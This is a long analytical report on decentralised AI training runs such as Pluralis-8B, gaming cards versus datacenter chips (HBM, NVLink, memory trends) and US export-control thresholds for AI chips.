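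Pluralis-8B went further in replacing datacenter hardware. The company Pluralis trained it with Agora from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and 330 contributor nodes took part at some point. Avraham and colleagues report that 55% of these nodes had RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, 23% had RTX 6000 Ada or RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a server card similar to the RTX 6000 Ada. None of these cards has HBM or NVLink.

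Each contributor's card held one pipeline stage with four of the model's 32 layers. Agora kept the optimiser's data in the computer's ordinary memory, leaving more room on the card. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of memory on the card, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

Many of these machines were probably not home computers. Half had more than about 500 GB of ordinary memory, which is typical of a server. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the participants as home users, cloud customers and small operators who rent out cards. The run is better evidence that gaming cards can train a model together than that ordinary households can supply them.

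Pluralis itself ran all 8 nodes in the first stage, all 16 in the last, and four in each of the five middle stages. Its cards were almost certainly RTX PRO 6000s. The first stage's eight nodes were rated at 4,030 trillion FLOP/s in total, or 504 trillion each, which matches the figure for that card. The last stage had the same rating per node. Pluralis's nodes were in a datacenter, but they too had neither HBM nor NVLink.

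If all 44 of Pluralis' nodes had the same card, they supplied about 56% of the arithmetic capacity during the most stable part of the run. Their share was 92% in one early snapshot of Pluralis' public dashboard. Pluralis also controlled who could join, and only its nodes averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They also present Agora as a system in which no single party has the full model. No contributor had it, but Pluralis could have assembled it because it had nodes in every stage and saved copies of the weights.

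### How efficient Pluralis-8B was

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second and used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP in total. Average utilisation was 24.2% over a stable period of 10,000 steps. It was 36 to 39% in the first and last stages but only 19 to 22% in the middle ones, where contributors with slower connections did much of the computation.

Above the 200-megabit minimum, extra bandwidth did not affect how much work a contributor did. Delay seemed to matter more. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have different cards. The L40S nodes did more work on average than the RTX PRO 6000 nodes, despite the L40S's lower arithmetic rating.

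Avraham and colleagues put the efficiency of the Pluralis-8B run at 63% of a centralised baseline, measured in tokens per unit of rated arithmetic capacity. The baseline, an ordinary training setup for Llama 3.1 8B on H100s, reached only about 32% utilisation, based on the dashboard's figures. Compared with a datacenter run at 40% utilisation, Pluralis-8B would have been about half as efficient.

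The reported measure of the model's quality is its training loss, which ended at 2.41 after 60,000 steps. A reference run on a uniform cluster had a slightly lower loss over the 27,000 steps it lasted. Both runs used the same compression and the same occasional averaging of weights, so the comparison shows that unreliable computers and connections did little harm, but not how the compression itself affected the loss.

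The run also continued through 669 contributor arrivals and 607 departures. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss was disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, learning slowed substantially when fewer than about 85% of the expected participants completed each round of averaging.

The SPES runs are further evidence that a model can train on cards without HBM. Zhang and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate L40S cards, though fast Ethernet connected them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they used servers of A800s, which are datacenter chips with HBM, linked by NVLink inside each server. Each chip processed 3,670 tokens per second, compared with 3,790 for centralised training on a much faster network.

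SPES-7B scored 72.1% on the easier version of ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 66.9% for a datacenter model of similar size trained on twice as much text. Zhang and colleagues also made a 9-billion-parameter model, which scored 81.5%, by copying and expanding part of Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the larger model's ability came from earlier datacenter training, because Qwen3-1.7B had been trained on 36 trillion tokens.

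In September 2026, Pluralis trained a newer model, Pluralis-13B, on 62.4 billion tokens to test an upgraded version of Agora. If the model has 13 billion parameters, as its name suggests, the run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth as much as Pluralis-8B.

### Reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 nodes to generate answers for further training of QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025.

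At 500 megabits per second, a node could download the weights of a model this size in 17 minutes while still generating answers with an older version. The nodes didn't need fast links to one another, but a central group of chips still updated the whole model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Macs without direct cable connections generate answers while a datacenter chip updates the model's weights. According to Pluralis, generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time in such runs. The Macs' large shared memory can hold the model and the key-value caches of dozens of simultaneous tasks.

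These runs start from an already trained model, usually one trained in a datacenter, so they are better evidence that reinforcement learning can be done without a large cluster than that training from scratch can.

### One operator with many large sites

A company that owns several datacenters can connect them with its own cables instead of the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA datacenter chips, with NVLink connecting the 72 chips in each rack.

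At 30% utilisation, the sites could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token. It estimates that training this model could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so each step would take about 4.8 seconds.

The sites would exchange full gradients at every step, so they would not need DiLoCo or similar methods. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and sending the gradients at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second takes about 190 milliseconds more. Even if computation stopped during the exchange, this would add less than 5% to the training time.

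Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the datacenter buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

This design has not been carried out, but companies have done smaller versions of it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby datacenter buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get enough power, because long connections add engineering work and points of failure.

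The 10-gigawatt design makes distance less important, but every site still needs all the parts of a datacenter, including HBM, NVLink and a fast internal network. Even the connection between sites provides about 37 gigabits per second for each chip at an average site. The best-connected contributor to Pluralis-8B had 7.7 gigabits per second for a whole computer, and the median contributor had 0.7.

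### How many gaming cards a frontier run would need

Pluralis-8B shows that training on cards without HBM or NVLink is possible, but the largest datacenter runs use vastly more computation. At the run's average utilisation, an RTX 5090 would deliver

209.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.242 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

in 100 days. The developer xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate, which made it the largest known run in 2025. Matching it in 100 days would take

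5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.4 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 million cards.

At their launch price, the cards alone would cost about $2.3 billion, and they could draw up to 650 megawatts. About 146,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same work, with the chips drawing about 100 megawatts.

Grok 4 no longer indicates the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have recently grown about fivefold a year, which would bring them to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The earlier projection, which started from runs in 2024, was 10²⁷ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's existing Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in training, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

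| Run to match in 100 days | FLOP | RTX 5090s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 million |
| 100 days at Fairwater Atlanta | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.9 million |
| Fivefold annual growth to December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 11 million |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these figures. However, the 24.2% utilisation includes the operator's well-connected first and last stages. Utilisation in the middle stages was roughly 20%, and at that rate the number of cards would rise by a fifth.

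These figures leave out the quality lost by training many replicas. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters. One replica would fill the memory of about 1,000 RTX 5090s, so 1.1 million cards would hold about 1,100 replicas. If Epoch AI's naive extrapolation for DiLoCo held at that number, the run would need about four times as much computation to reach the same quality. Adding cards to make up for this would create more replicas and raise the penalty further.

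Wider models leave more time for each transfer, and Avraham and colleagues expect this to also help hide network delay. But a card's memory limits how many layers it can hold, so a larger model needs more stages, and each group of tokens makes more trips across the internet.

Pluralis could have sped up its run by adding nodes to the last stage, which was the slowest, but it expected the nodes' weights to drift apart and slow learning by more than the extra speed would make up for. It also limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time, though 612 different clients asked to join, and only about a third of them got in. At that scale, the number of contributors Agora could absorb limited the run more than the number willing to join.

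### Whether anyone could gather enough chips

Epoch AI argues that bandwidth is unlikely to stop decentralised training from growing soon. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to reduce traffic. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data while computation continues could allow another fourfold increase. Covenant-72B supports part of this argument, since its model was about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 and its peers waited far less for each exchange.

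Epoch AI sees gathering enough computing power as the harder problem. It found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier training runs, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than those runs in late 2025. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The 2026 runs suggest the trend may already have slowed. Twentyfold growth from late 2025 would imply a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run described here, used about a twentieth of that.

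Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to judge how long the growth could last. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at full efficiency, or 5 × 10²⁴ at Pluralis-8B's utilisation. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for running specialised chips, has equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money could pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI datacenters, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

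Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could continue for three to six years. It still considers them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Companies that can afford frontier training can build datacenters, which are more efficient, so decentralised networks would have to attract hardware from elsewhere.

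Alexander Long of Pluralis is more optimistic. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he argues that a network that pays its members could gather more computing power than any single company, and so might train the best models even if it used its hardware less efficiently. Participants could also use cheap electricity in places unsuited to a large datacenter and would not need to build one large cooling system.

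Long also uses Bitcoin as a precedent, but measures it by electricity use. The network drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would draw about 240 megawatts. By this measure, a network that pays its participants looks about 70 times as large as one of the biggest corporate purchases of AI chips.

Epoch AI's cost comparison is more relevant to training. Bitcoin chips cannot train language models, and AI hardware costs much more per watt. In the 10-gigawatt study, buildings and racks cost about $24 billion per gigawatt, so investment on the scale of Bitcoin's would buy a little over one gigawatt of AI capacity, not 17. Bitcoin miners also hardly need to communicate, whereas a million cards training one model would have to exchange data for months.

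Long's argument is strongest where the hardware already exists and its owners would accept a small payment for idle time. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while the largest datacenters each held about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. Even a small share of these chips would be enough for a very large run, but Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to get access to only a fraction of them.

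## Whether consumer devices are gaining datacenter memory and links

The number of gaming cards needed to match a frontier training run depends on how quickly gaming cards and datacenter chips each improve. Since 2018, NVIDIA's datacenter chips have pulled further ahead of its gaming cards in arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. Some consumer computers have gained a lot of memory in that time, but that memory is much slower than HBM.

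### Growth since 2018

The table shows NVIDIA's top gaming card and main datacenter chip in each generation. Arithmetic speeds are dense rates for 16-bit inputs with 32-bit accumulation, and link speeds include both directions. The V100 dates from 2017 but was still the top datacenter chip when the RTX 2080 Ti went on sale in September 2018.

| Chip | Year | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Fastest link (GB/s) |
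|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 56.9 | 616 | 11 | 100 (NVLink) |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 71.2 | 936 | 24 | 112.5 (NVLink) |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 165.2 | 1,008 | 24 | 64 (PCIe) |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 209.5 | 1,792 | 32 | 128 (PCIe) |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 900 | 16 | 300 (NVLink) |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1,555 | 40 | 600 (NVLink) |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3,350 | 80 | 900 (NVLink) |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 192 | 1,800 (NVLink) |
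| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 19,200 | 288 | 3,000 (NVLink) |

The arithmetic speed of the top gaming card rose 3.7-fold between September 2018 and January 2025, doubling every 3.4 years. The arithmetic speed of datacenter GPUs rose 32-fold in about nine years, from the V100 to Rubin, doubling every 1.8 years.

Two studies give longer trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI accelerators from 2010 to 2023. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 years of server hardware. It gives growth rates per two years, such as 1.6 times for memory bandwidth, which is equivalent to doubling every 2.9 years.

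| Doubling time in years | Gaming cards, 2018–2025 | Datacenter chips, 2017–2026 | Epoch AI | Gholami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Memory capacity | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Links | 18 | 2.7 | – | 4.1 |

The studies' figures for growth in arithmetic performance differ partly because of number formats. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years is for 32-bit numbers, and Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives the same figure for 16-bit numbers. Gholami and colleagues report a faster rate, which probably includes the switch from longer to shorter numbers. They credit that switch with a gain of more than tenfold.

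Both studies found that memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed, a problem known as the memory wall. In NVIDIA's latest chips, bandwidth has outpaced 16-bit arithmetic, rising 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin while 16-bit speed rose fourfold. But 8-bit speed rose almost ninefold, so memory still fell behind it. According to SemiAnalysis, lower-precision arithmetic also gained more from Blackwell, the B200's generation, to Rubin, with speed rising about 3.5-fold for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but only 1.6-fold for 16-bit.

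The gaming cards' figure for link bandwidth is poor because NVIDIA replaced NVLink with PCIe. PCIe bandwidth itself grew quickly, doubling every 3.2 years from 32 GB/s on the RTX 2080 Ti to 128 GB/s on the RTX 5090.

The gap between datacenter and consumer GPUs has widened since 2018, mostly after 2020. In 2018, the datacenter V100 had 2.2 times the arithmetic speed of the consumer RTX 2080 Ti, about 1.5 times its bandwidth and memory capacity, and three times its link speed. Rubin has 19 times the RTX 5090's arithmetic speed, 11 times its bandwidth, nine times its capacity and 23 times its link speed. In Epoch AI's separate data on 1,948 graphics chips of all kinds from 2006 to 2021, bandwidth doubled every 3.6 years and capacity every 3.0 years, slightly faster than for AI accelerators.

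Some of the increase came from building bigger packages. Blackwell datacenter chips each have two pieces of silicon, both about as large as the manufacturing process allows, and Rubin also has two. The RTX 5090 has one, about the same size as the RTX 2080 Ti's. Rubin has 11 times the RTX 5090's bandwidth in total, but 5.4 times as much per piece of silicon. The RTX 5090 is also almost two years old, and a successor would close part of the gap.

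### Why gaming cards lost HBM

AMD's Fiji, a gaming chip from 2015, was the first product with HBM, according to AI Frontiers. NVIDIA announced its first datacenter chip with HBM the following year. Fiji had 512 GB/s of bandwidth but only 4 GB of memory, because each early HBM stack held 1 GB. AMD's Radeon VII of 2019 had 16 GB of memory and about 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth, far more than the RTX 2080 Ti's bandwidth.

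AMD then went back to GDDR for its gaming cards. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists 640 GB/s for AMD's RX 9070, released in 2025, which is less bandwidth than AMD offered in a gaming card six years earlier.

Cost is the most likely reason consumer graphics cards don't use HBM, since HBM needs stacking and an interposer. Games also need less memory bandwidth if the chip has a large cache, because they reuse much of their data while drawing an image. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, NVIDIA raised arithmetic speed 2.3-fold and memory bandwidth by only 8%, but made the shared cache 12 times as large. A cache helps far less with text generation, where the chip may read tens of gigabytes of weights for every token.

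HBM would be even harder to justify in a gaming card today. TrendForce (2025) reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, compared with 1.7 times for GDDR7. Giving the RTX 5090 32 GB of HBM would use as much capacity as 128 GB of standard DRAM, while its current 32 GB of GDDR7 uses as much as about 54 GB.

A collapse in AI demand could leave manufacturers with spare HBM and make it cheap enough for gaming cards. A company might also use HBM if enough buyers wanted fast text generation at home. But GDDR7 can still get much faster. The standard allows 48 gigabits per second on each wire, compared with 28 on the RTX 5090, so a card with the same 512 wires could reach about 3,070 GB/s, close to the H100's bandwidth, without HBM.

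### Why gaming cards lost NVLink

The NVLink connectors on the RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 3090 could join two cards. Their main use in gaming was SLI, NVIDIA's method for having several cards draw the same game. SLI was already disappearing by 2020. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 Review* notes that the RTX 3090 was the only card in its series with the connector and that NVIDIA was leaving future SLI development to game makers. When the RTX 4090 came out without the connector in 2022, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had needed that part of the chip and used it for more AI processing.

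NVIDIA may also have wanted to protect sales of its more expensive products, since it limits gaming cards in other ways. The RTX 2080 Ti shares its chip design with a workstation card, the Quadro RTX 6000. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the workstation card does 16-bit matrix arithmetic 15% faster than the gaming card when both keep 16-bit totals. With the 32-bit totals that developers normally use in training, the workstation card is 2.3 times as fast, because the gaming card drops to half speed.

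That motive cannot fully explain the decision, because NVIDIA later removed NVLink from its workstation cards too. NVLink could connect two RTX A6000 cards, released in 2020, to provide 96 GB of memory, but the A6000's successor had no NVLink connector.

Bringing back the old NVLink connector would achieve little, since the RTX 5090's PCIe slot is already slightly faster. NVIDIA's Blackwell datacenter chips use a newer version of PCIe that is twice as fast, at 256 GB/s, and gaming cards may eventually get it too. Matching current NVLink speeds would take up much more of the chip's edge and require a switch to join many cards. Lifting the block on direct transfers over PCIe would be much cheaper.

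### Adding memory to existing cards

Manufacturers can increase memory capacity without changing the processor. NVIDIA uses the same chip design for the RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, and Chips and Cheese lists the same 512 data wires and memory speed for both. But the workstation card has 96 GB of memory and the gaming card has 32 GB, because the workstation card has higher-capacity memory chips on both sides of its circuit board.

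Workshops in China move the processor of an RTX 4090 gaming card to a new board with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights takes up 35 GB, so it fits on this card but not on an RTX 5090. The memory bandwidth stays the same, which limits the card to about 29 tokens per second at most with that model. The card's links are also no better than before.

### Computers with a large shared memory

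The biggest increases in consumer memory capacity have come from computers whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of LPDDR, such as Apple's desktops. In 2026 NVIDIA announced a Windows competitor, the RTX Spark, with up to 128 GB of memory and 300 GB/s of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils RTX Spark Superchip at Computex 2026* (2026) reports that Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and others planned laptops with the RTX Spark, and that NVIDIA says the chip can run 120-billion-parameter models.

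At 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up 60 GB. If it uses every weight for each token, the chip can generate at most five tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses only 5 billion weights for each token could reach 120 tokens per second. These sparse models suit computers with a lot of slow memory, because the computer has to store all the weights but reads only a few of them for each token.

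The RTX Spark has about three times the memory bandwidth of the earlier example laptop, but only half that of the top gaming card of 2018. NVIDIA advertises a quadrillion operations per second for it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark as the chip that finally makes local AI*, this figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, which means skipping zeros. If its speeds at different precisions are in the same proportion as the RTX 5090's, the RTX Spark can do about 62 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

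The RTX Spark also has a form of NVLink, which connects the GPU and CPU within the machine at 600 GB/s, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026). This link does not connect the RTX Spark to other computers.

NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has nearly the same chip and somewhat less memory bandwidth, at 273 GB/s. Unlike an ordinary consumer computer, it also has a network adapter from NVIDIA's datacenter range, rated at 200 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark* page says up to four of these machines can work together on larger models.

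The DGX Spark can send 0.4 bytes one way over its network for every 1,000 FLOP it performs, based on its estimated arithmetic speed. An H100 can send 0.05 bytes over its cluster network and 0.46 over NVLink. By the earlier formula for tensor parallelism, about 14 DGX Sparks could share a layer before communication took longer than arithmetic. The DGX Spark is therefore the best example of a datacenter link reaching a desktop computer, although its ratio is high partly because its arithmetic is slow.

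Owners can also connect Macs with Thunderbolt cables. Thunderbolt 5 normally carries 80 gigabits per second (10 GB/s) each way, 1/45 the speed of an H100's NVLink. In late 2025, Apple added a feature that lets Macs read each other's memory directly over these cables, which reduces the delay of each message.

The shorter delay helps with text generation. An M5 Ultra needs at least 117 milliseconds to read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each. If four of them split every layer, each would read a quarter of the weights in 29 milliseconds. They would also combine their results about 160 times per token. If each exchange took 50 microseconds, this would add 8 milliseconds, so the four Macs would be about three times as fast as one. During training, each exchange covers thousands of tokens, so the links' low bandwidth would matter much more.

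### Stacked memory in phones

Phone memory may also get wider connections. Samsung said in early 2025 that it planned to introduce LPW DRAM, a stacked, low-power memory, in 2028. It would provide more than 200 GB/s of bandwidth and use 1.9 picojoules per bit, or about 3 watts at 200 GB/s. The LPDDR5 module in the earlier comparison uses roughly the same power for a quarter of the bandwidth.

On the example phone, this would raise the limit for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight from 13 to 50 tokens per second. The RTX 5090's memory would still be nine times as fast as the phone's, and Rubin's 96 times as fast. LPW DRAM is still only planned, and makers might introduce it only in expensive phones.

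### The memory shortage

Consumer devices have caught up most in memory capacity, but a shortage now makes extra memory more expensive. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM costs rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because manufacturers were shifting production to HBM. Each gigabyte of HBM they make displaces several gigabytes of ordinary memory. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM needs three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as DDR5, close to TrendForce's figure.

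By the higher figure, the 288 GB of HBM in one Rubin chip uses as much manufacturing capacity as the memory of 72 laptops with 16 GB each. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has 20.7 TB of HBM. According to NVIDIA, it can also have up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, the memory used in laptops and phones, for its ordinary processors. Together, the two kinds of memory use about as much manufacturing capacity as the memory of 8,600 such laptops.

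TrendForce cites a forecast that AI would use the equivalent of almost 20% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026, while total capacity would grow only 10 to 15% a year. If AI's use doubled within a year, the increase would exceed the new capacity and leave less memory for everything else. Gaming cards face the same competition. TrendForce reports that demand for GDDR7, which these cards use, has also surged as more people use AI models.

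AI companies can pay more for memory than most consumers can. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that four large US chip designers spent $32 billion on HBM in 2025, up from $12 billion in 2024. Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the HBM produced in 2025 and that prices jumped in early 2026. The combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB/s, equal to that of 39 million RTX 5090s, and is growing about fourfold a year.

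The memory shortage is a weaker barrier than the physical differences between HBM and other memory, because new factories could end the shortage. For now, it gives manufacturers a reason to sell computers with less memory. NVIDIA launched the DGX Spark with 128 GB and now also lists a 64 GB version.

### Links across a whole rack

Datacenter links have become faster per chip and also connect more chips. NVLink now connects 72 chips in a rack instead of eight in a server, and NVIDIA says Blackwell's version can support up to 576.

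In 2020, two RTX 3090s linked by NVLink had 48 GB of memory between them, while a server with eight A100s had 320 GB, about seven times as much. A Rubin rack now has 20.7 TB, while a gaming card has no NVLink and only its own 32 GB, so chips in the rack can reach about 650 times as much memory over their fastest links. At 16 bytes per parameter, the rack could hold the weights, gradients and optimiser data of a 1.3-trillion-parameter model.

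Mixture-of-experts models are one reason for linking whole racks (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*). If all of a model's experts are in the same rack, the data they exchange can stay on NVLink.

NVIDIA projects that its Rubin racks could train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters in a month using a quarter as many chips as its first Blackwell racks would need. The increase in 16-bit arithmetic alone would not provide that large an improvement, so it probably also depends on shorter number formats, faster memory and faster links.

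A household could not easily power a rack like this, even if NVIDIA sold one to consumers. A Blackwell Ultra chip can use up to 1,400 watts, so the rack's 72 chips can use about 100 kilowatts. An ordinary household circuit in the United States supplies at most 1.8 kilowatts.

### Running a model and training one

Consumer devices are much closer to datacenter chips at running models than at training them. The table gives the largest model that fits in each device's memory for each task, assuming 4 bits per weight for running and 16 bytes per parameter for training. These figures leave out the key-value cache and activations, so the real limits are lower. The last column gives the time to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens at 40% utilisation, counting only arithmetic. Some devices do not have enough memory to train this model on their own.

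| Device | Memory (GB) | Largest model it can run (parameters) | Largest model it can train (parameters) | Time to train the 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 64 billion | 2 billion | 2.9 years |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 | 192 billion | 6 billion | 1.2 years |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 256 billion | 8 billion | About 10 years |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 512 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | – |
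| H100 | 80 | 160 billion | 5 billion | 7 months |
| Rubin | 288 | 576 billion | 18 billion | 8 weeks |

A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight would barely fit on an M5 Ultra, but two Macs joined by a cable could hold it comfortably. If the model used 32 billion parameters for each token, one M5 Ultra could generate up to 75 tokens per second.

Better small models are also making consumer devices more useful. When an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500, Epoch AI estimated that the card could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. For open models of any size, Epoch AI put the delay at about four months in early 2026, but the largest of these need far more memory than a gaming card has.

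These comparisons apply to one person using a model. A company serving millions of people needs many devices, so its costs depend partly on each device's bandwidth and power use.

Extra memory helps much less with training. Four DGX Sparks have enough memory to train a 32-billion-parameter model, not counting activations, and their links are reasonably fast relative to their computing speed. But at 20 tokens per parameter and 40% utilisation, the training run would take almost 40 years. Such machines are more useful for fine-tuning, which can take far less computation. Some fine-tuning methods also update only a small set of added weights, so they need little memory for gradients and optimiser data.

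Large training runs are getting harder to match with gaming cards. The top gaming card's arithmetic speed has risen about 23% a year since 2018, while the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the number of the latest gaming cards needed to match the largest run in the same time would roughly quadruple each year.

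## Export rules that count arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link speed

Datacenter chips are well ahead of gaming cards on every measure, but an export rule must set thresholds on specific measures. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, has tried several combinations since 2022. These attempts show how well each measure separates datacenter chips from gaming cards and how easily a chip maker can design around it.

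### How the rules score a chip

US rules measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

The TPP score uses dense rates (those without sparsity) and whichever number format gives the highest result. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,676 trillion without it, so the card's TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

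A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The RTX 5090 has about 750 square millimetres of silicon and a density of 8.9. The H100 is slightly larger but has a density of 19.4.

The table compares NVIDIA's standard products with versions it made for China. The link speed listed is for NVLink on chips that have it and for PCIe on the rest.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
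|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 1,555 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 1,555 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,286 | 1,008 | 64 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | 128 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (for China) | 4,750 | 1,344 | 128 |

### The 2022 rule required fast arithmetic and fast links

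The bureau's first rule on AI chips for China, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered only chips with both an arithmetic score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and links of at least 600 GB/s. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the link figure included data moving in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory, so it covered NVLink and PCIe but not memory bandwidth. The A100, NVIDIA's main datacenter chip of 2020, was just above both thresholds.

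The RTX 4090 went on sale five days after the bureau released the rule. It exceeded the arithmetic threshold, but its PCIe connection had only about a tenth of the link speed needed for the restriction to apply, so NVIDIA could still sell it in China.

NVIDIA could also keep selling datacenter chips in China if it slowed their links. It made the A800 and H800 by cutting the NVLink speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s. Including PCIe, the H800's links totaled 528 GB/s, below the link-speed threshold. The H800's TPP was more than three times its threshold, but the rule restricted only chips that reached both thresholds. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s.

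### The 2023 rule dropped the link test

The bureau removed the link test a year later. A summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), adds that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the link test. (One of the bureau's replies to comments says it kept the test, but the new thresholds do not include it.)

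The 2023 rule has two tiers:

| Tier | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of at least 4,800 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of 3.2 to 5.92 |

The bureau added density to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller datacenter chips. If a company divided an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would fall into the upper tier. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to escape both tiers, several times what a factory can make in one piece.

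Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside both tiers, whatever their performance density. Ten of them could match an H100's arithmetic, but they would have to exchange much more data with one another. The rule therefore depends partly on communication between chips being difficult, even though it has no link test.

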